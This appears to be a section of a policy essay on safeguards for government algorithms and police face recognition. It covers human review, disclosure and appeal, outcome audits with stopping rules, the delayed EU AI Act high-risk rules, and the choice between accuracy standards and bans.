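Some human checks seem to work. London officers arrested none of the people whom live face recognition wrongly flagged in 2024–25. Michigan later reversed a smaller share of the fraud findings that investigators had handled than of those the computer made alone, although the two sets of cases may have differed. A London officer can ask a person's name and get information that the software didn't have. An official who has 20 seconds and sees only the machine's output has little basis for disagreeing with it. Human oversight is therefore likely to work best when the reviewer can check the output against independent information.

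Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee it effectively and that it improves their decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green does not want to remove people from these decisions or ban all government algorithms.

The demand for evidence would have been a serious obstacle for MiDAS. Public approval is less certain to protect people, because most voters may never face the system they approve. The Dutch parliament passed the laws behind the childcare benefits scandal, and Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners approved the 2019 face recognition policy that failed to prevent Woodruff's arrest.

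### Notice and appeal

People can challenge a machine's part in a decision only if someone discloses it. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, describes a drunk-driving case in Arizona. The judge learned that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to write the arrest report, found no probable cause and released the suspect. The case shows that disclosure can change an outcome, but it doesn't show that the report was false or that the suspect was sober. If courts reject accurate reports because officers disclosed using AI to write them, some guilty people will go free.

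Detroit's settlement also requires disclosure. Police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers if they used face recognition as evidence, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The ACLU says instead that police must give the search forms to the prosecutor whenever they used face recognition in a case that leads to charges, and that defence lawyers may then be able to get them.

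Disclosure does little for people who cannot respond if the agency treats their silence as proof, as happened under Robodebt and MiDAS. Suppose an agency falsely accuses 1,000 people, 300 of them appeal and 270 win. If everyone else owes the money by default, 730 innocent people still have a debt. If the agency has to prove each accusation, failing to answer a letter no longer creates a debt, but the agency also has to let go of real overpayments it cannot prove. When Michigan reviewed its fraud findings, it dropped some cases because it could not prove them.

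No appeal can undo a strike, so the checks that US Central Command has added to Maven have to work before launch.

### Audits and a rule for stopping

An appeal corrects only one decision, as Robodebt's victims found. In an *outcome audit*, an agency checks a random sample of flags, including ones nobody contested, to estimate how often the whole system is right. This gives officials feedback they often lack. Michigan's full review did much the same by including cases that claimants had not appealed, but the state published it about two years after ending automated fraud decisions.

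Detroit's settlement required police to audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup, they had to tell the prosecutor. The police told BridgeDetroit that they had finished the audit but did not immediately provide a summary of the findings. The audit may help someone overturn a conviction, but the public can't use it to judge whether police should keep using the software unless the findings are published.

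An agency should also decide in advance which audit result would make it switch a system off. Suppose the limit is 10 wrong flags in a random sample of 100. A system with 5% of its flags wrong would exceed that limit in only about 1% of audits, while one with 20% wrong would exceed it in more than 99%. Michigan's computer, which got 85% of its fraud findings wrong, would have failed its first audit.

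Amsterdam chose to abandon Smart Check before it had come to depend on the model. An agency that has already dismissed the caseworkers its software replaced, however, may be unable to switch the software off without delaying everyone's benefits. An agency that wants to be able to stop therefore has to keep enough trained staff to do the work without the software.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes several of these safeguards, but most of its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. These systems include many police tools, as well as systems that help public authorities decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The rules for them were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement.

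Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use on that date into compliance, unless the systems' design changes significantly. A welfare agency could therefore start using a fraud model in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years before the rules applied. The delay also affects the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make decisions about them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

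Once the rules apply, police who use face recognition on recorded images to search for a suspect will have to request authorisation from a court or another authority within 48 hours. myctrl.tools' *Article 26.10* exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. That exemption may well cover searches like the one that led to Robert Dillon, in which police had a picture but no name.

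Police will also have to record every use and may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on" a match. If courts interpret "solely" to allow decisions based on a match and a lineup, European police could repeat Detroit's mistake.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires that high-risk systems allow effective human oversight. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias. But knowing about the bias does not necessarily give an official the time or evidence to correct an error, so Green's objection applies here too.

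The omnibus also changed organisations' general duty to train staff. They previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, and now must take measures to support that understanding. But the omnibus gives more organisations a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. That could help a city run tests like Amsterdam's, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the new legal basis does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

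Some of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Police may not use AI to predict from profiling or personality traits alone that someone will commit a crime, and they may use live face recognition in public places only for certain purposes. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a European version of Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside it.

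### Face recognition laws in US states

At least 15 US states restrict or regulate face recognition, according to BridgeDetroit. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) groups the state laws by type. Some require probable cause, and others limit searches to serious or violent crimes.

Limiting facial recognition to serious crimes could have protected Robert Williams, whom police suspected of stealing watches from a shop. It probably would not have protected Dillon, because police suspected him of trying to lure away a child, which is a serious crime. A probable-cause rule may not help much either if police need to show only that the person in the picture probably committed a crime. Clear footage of the crime would meet that standard, even if the software then returned only lookalikes.

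New Jersey requires that defendants be told when police used face recognition in an investigation, BridgeDetroit reports. A state legislative committee has also advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. The limit would apply at the step where many of the known errors led to arrests.

Rules that regulate only how a police department uses its own software would not cover matches that come from elsewhere. Detroit police can ask the Michigan State Police to run searches for them, though the department says it includes these searches in its monthly reports. The match that led Fargo police to Angela Lipps came from a neighbouring department, and Kimberlee Williams's name came from someone on an email list.

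### Accuracy standards or bans?

A minimum accuracy standard, in line with ITIF's advice to use only the best algorithms, would prevent police from using the least accurate products. This could sharply reduce false matches and the gaps between demographic groups, especially if the standard tested products on realistic images and set a separate limit for each group.

Gerchick and Cagle worry that such a standard would also give police permission to expand their use of the technology. A law that allows any system scoring above 98% would become less restrictive as software improved, until almost every product passed. It would not limit how many cameras police could install or whom they could follow.

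A ban prevents this kind of surveillance as well as false matches, and outsiders can monitor compliance without access to secret software or police files. A growing number of US cities and counties prohibit government use of face recognition, and the ACLU supports a federal moratorium on its use by police and immigration authorities. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, told BridgeDetroit he was glad searches in Detroit had fallen but the number "should be zero".

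A ban would also end legitimate uses. The Michigan State Police argue that examiners would then have to compare images by hand, which would make investigations slower and more expensive and put the public at greater risk. Human examiners also make many mistakes. But without the software, police would rarely search millions of photographs, so far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion for resembling a stranger.

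One way to choose between a standard and a ban is to ask whether a use of facial recognition would be acceptable if every match were correct. Most people would probably accept identifying a kidnapper from a security camera image. That use needs realistic accuracy standards and independent evidence before an arrest. Recording the name of everyone at a peaceful protest would be wrong even with perfect software, so it should be banned. Detroit's 2019 policy drew a similar line, allowing searches for suspects in violent crimes and home invasions but prohibiting live video surveillance and use at protests.

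Hartzog and Selinger would object that even the acceptable uses make face recognition seem normal and give a later government tools it can use against its critics. Repealing rules about what the technology may be used for is easier than removing cameras and databases. Detroit's settlement bars the police from weakening its protections, but a federal court can enforce it for only four years from 2024.
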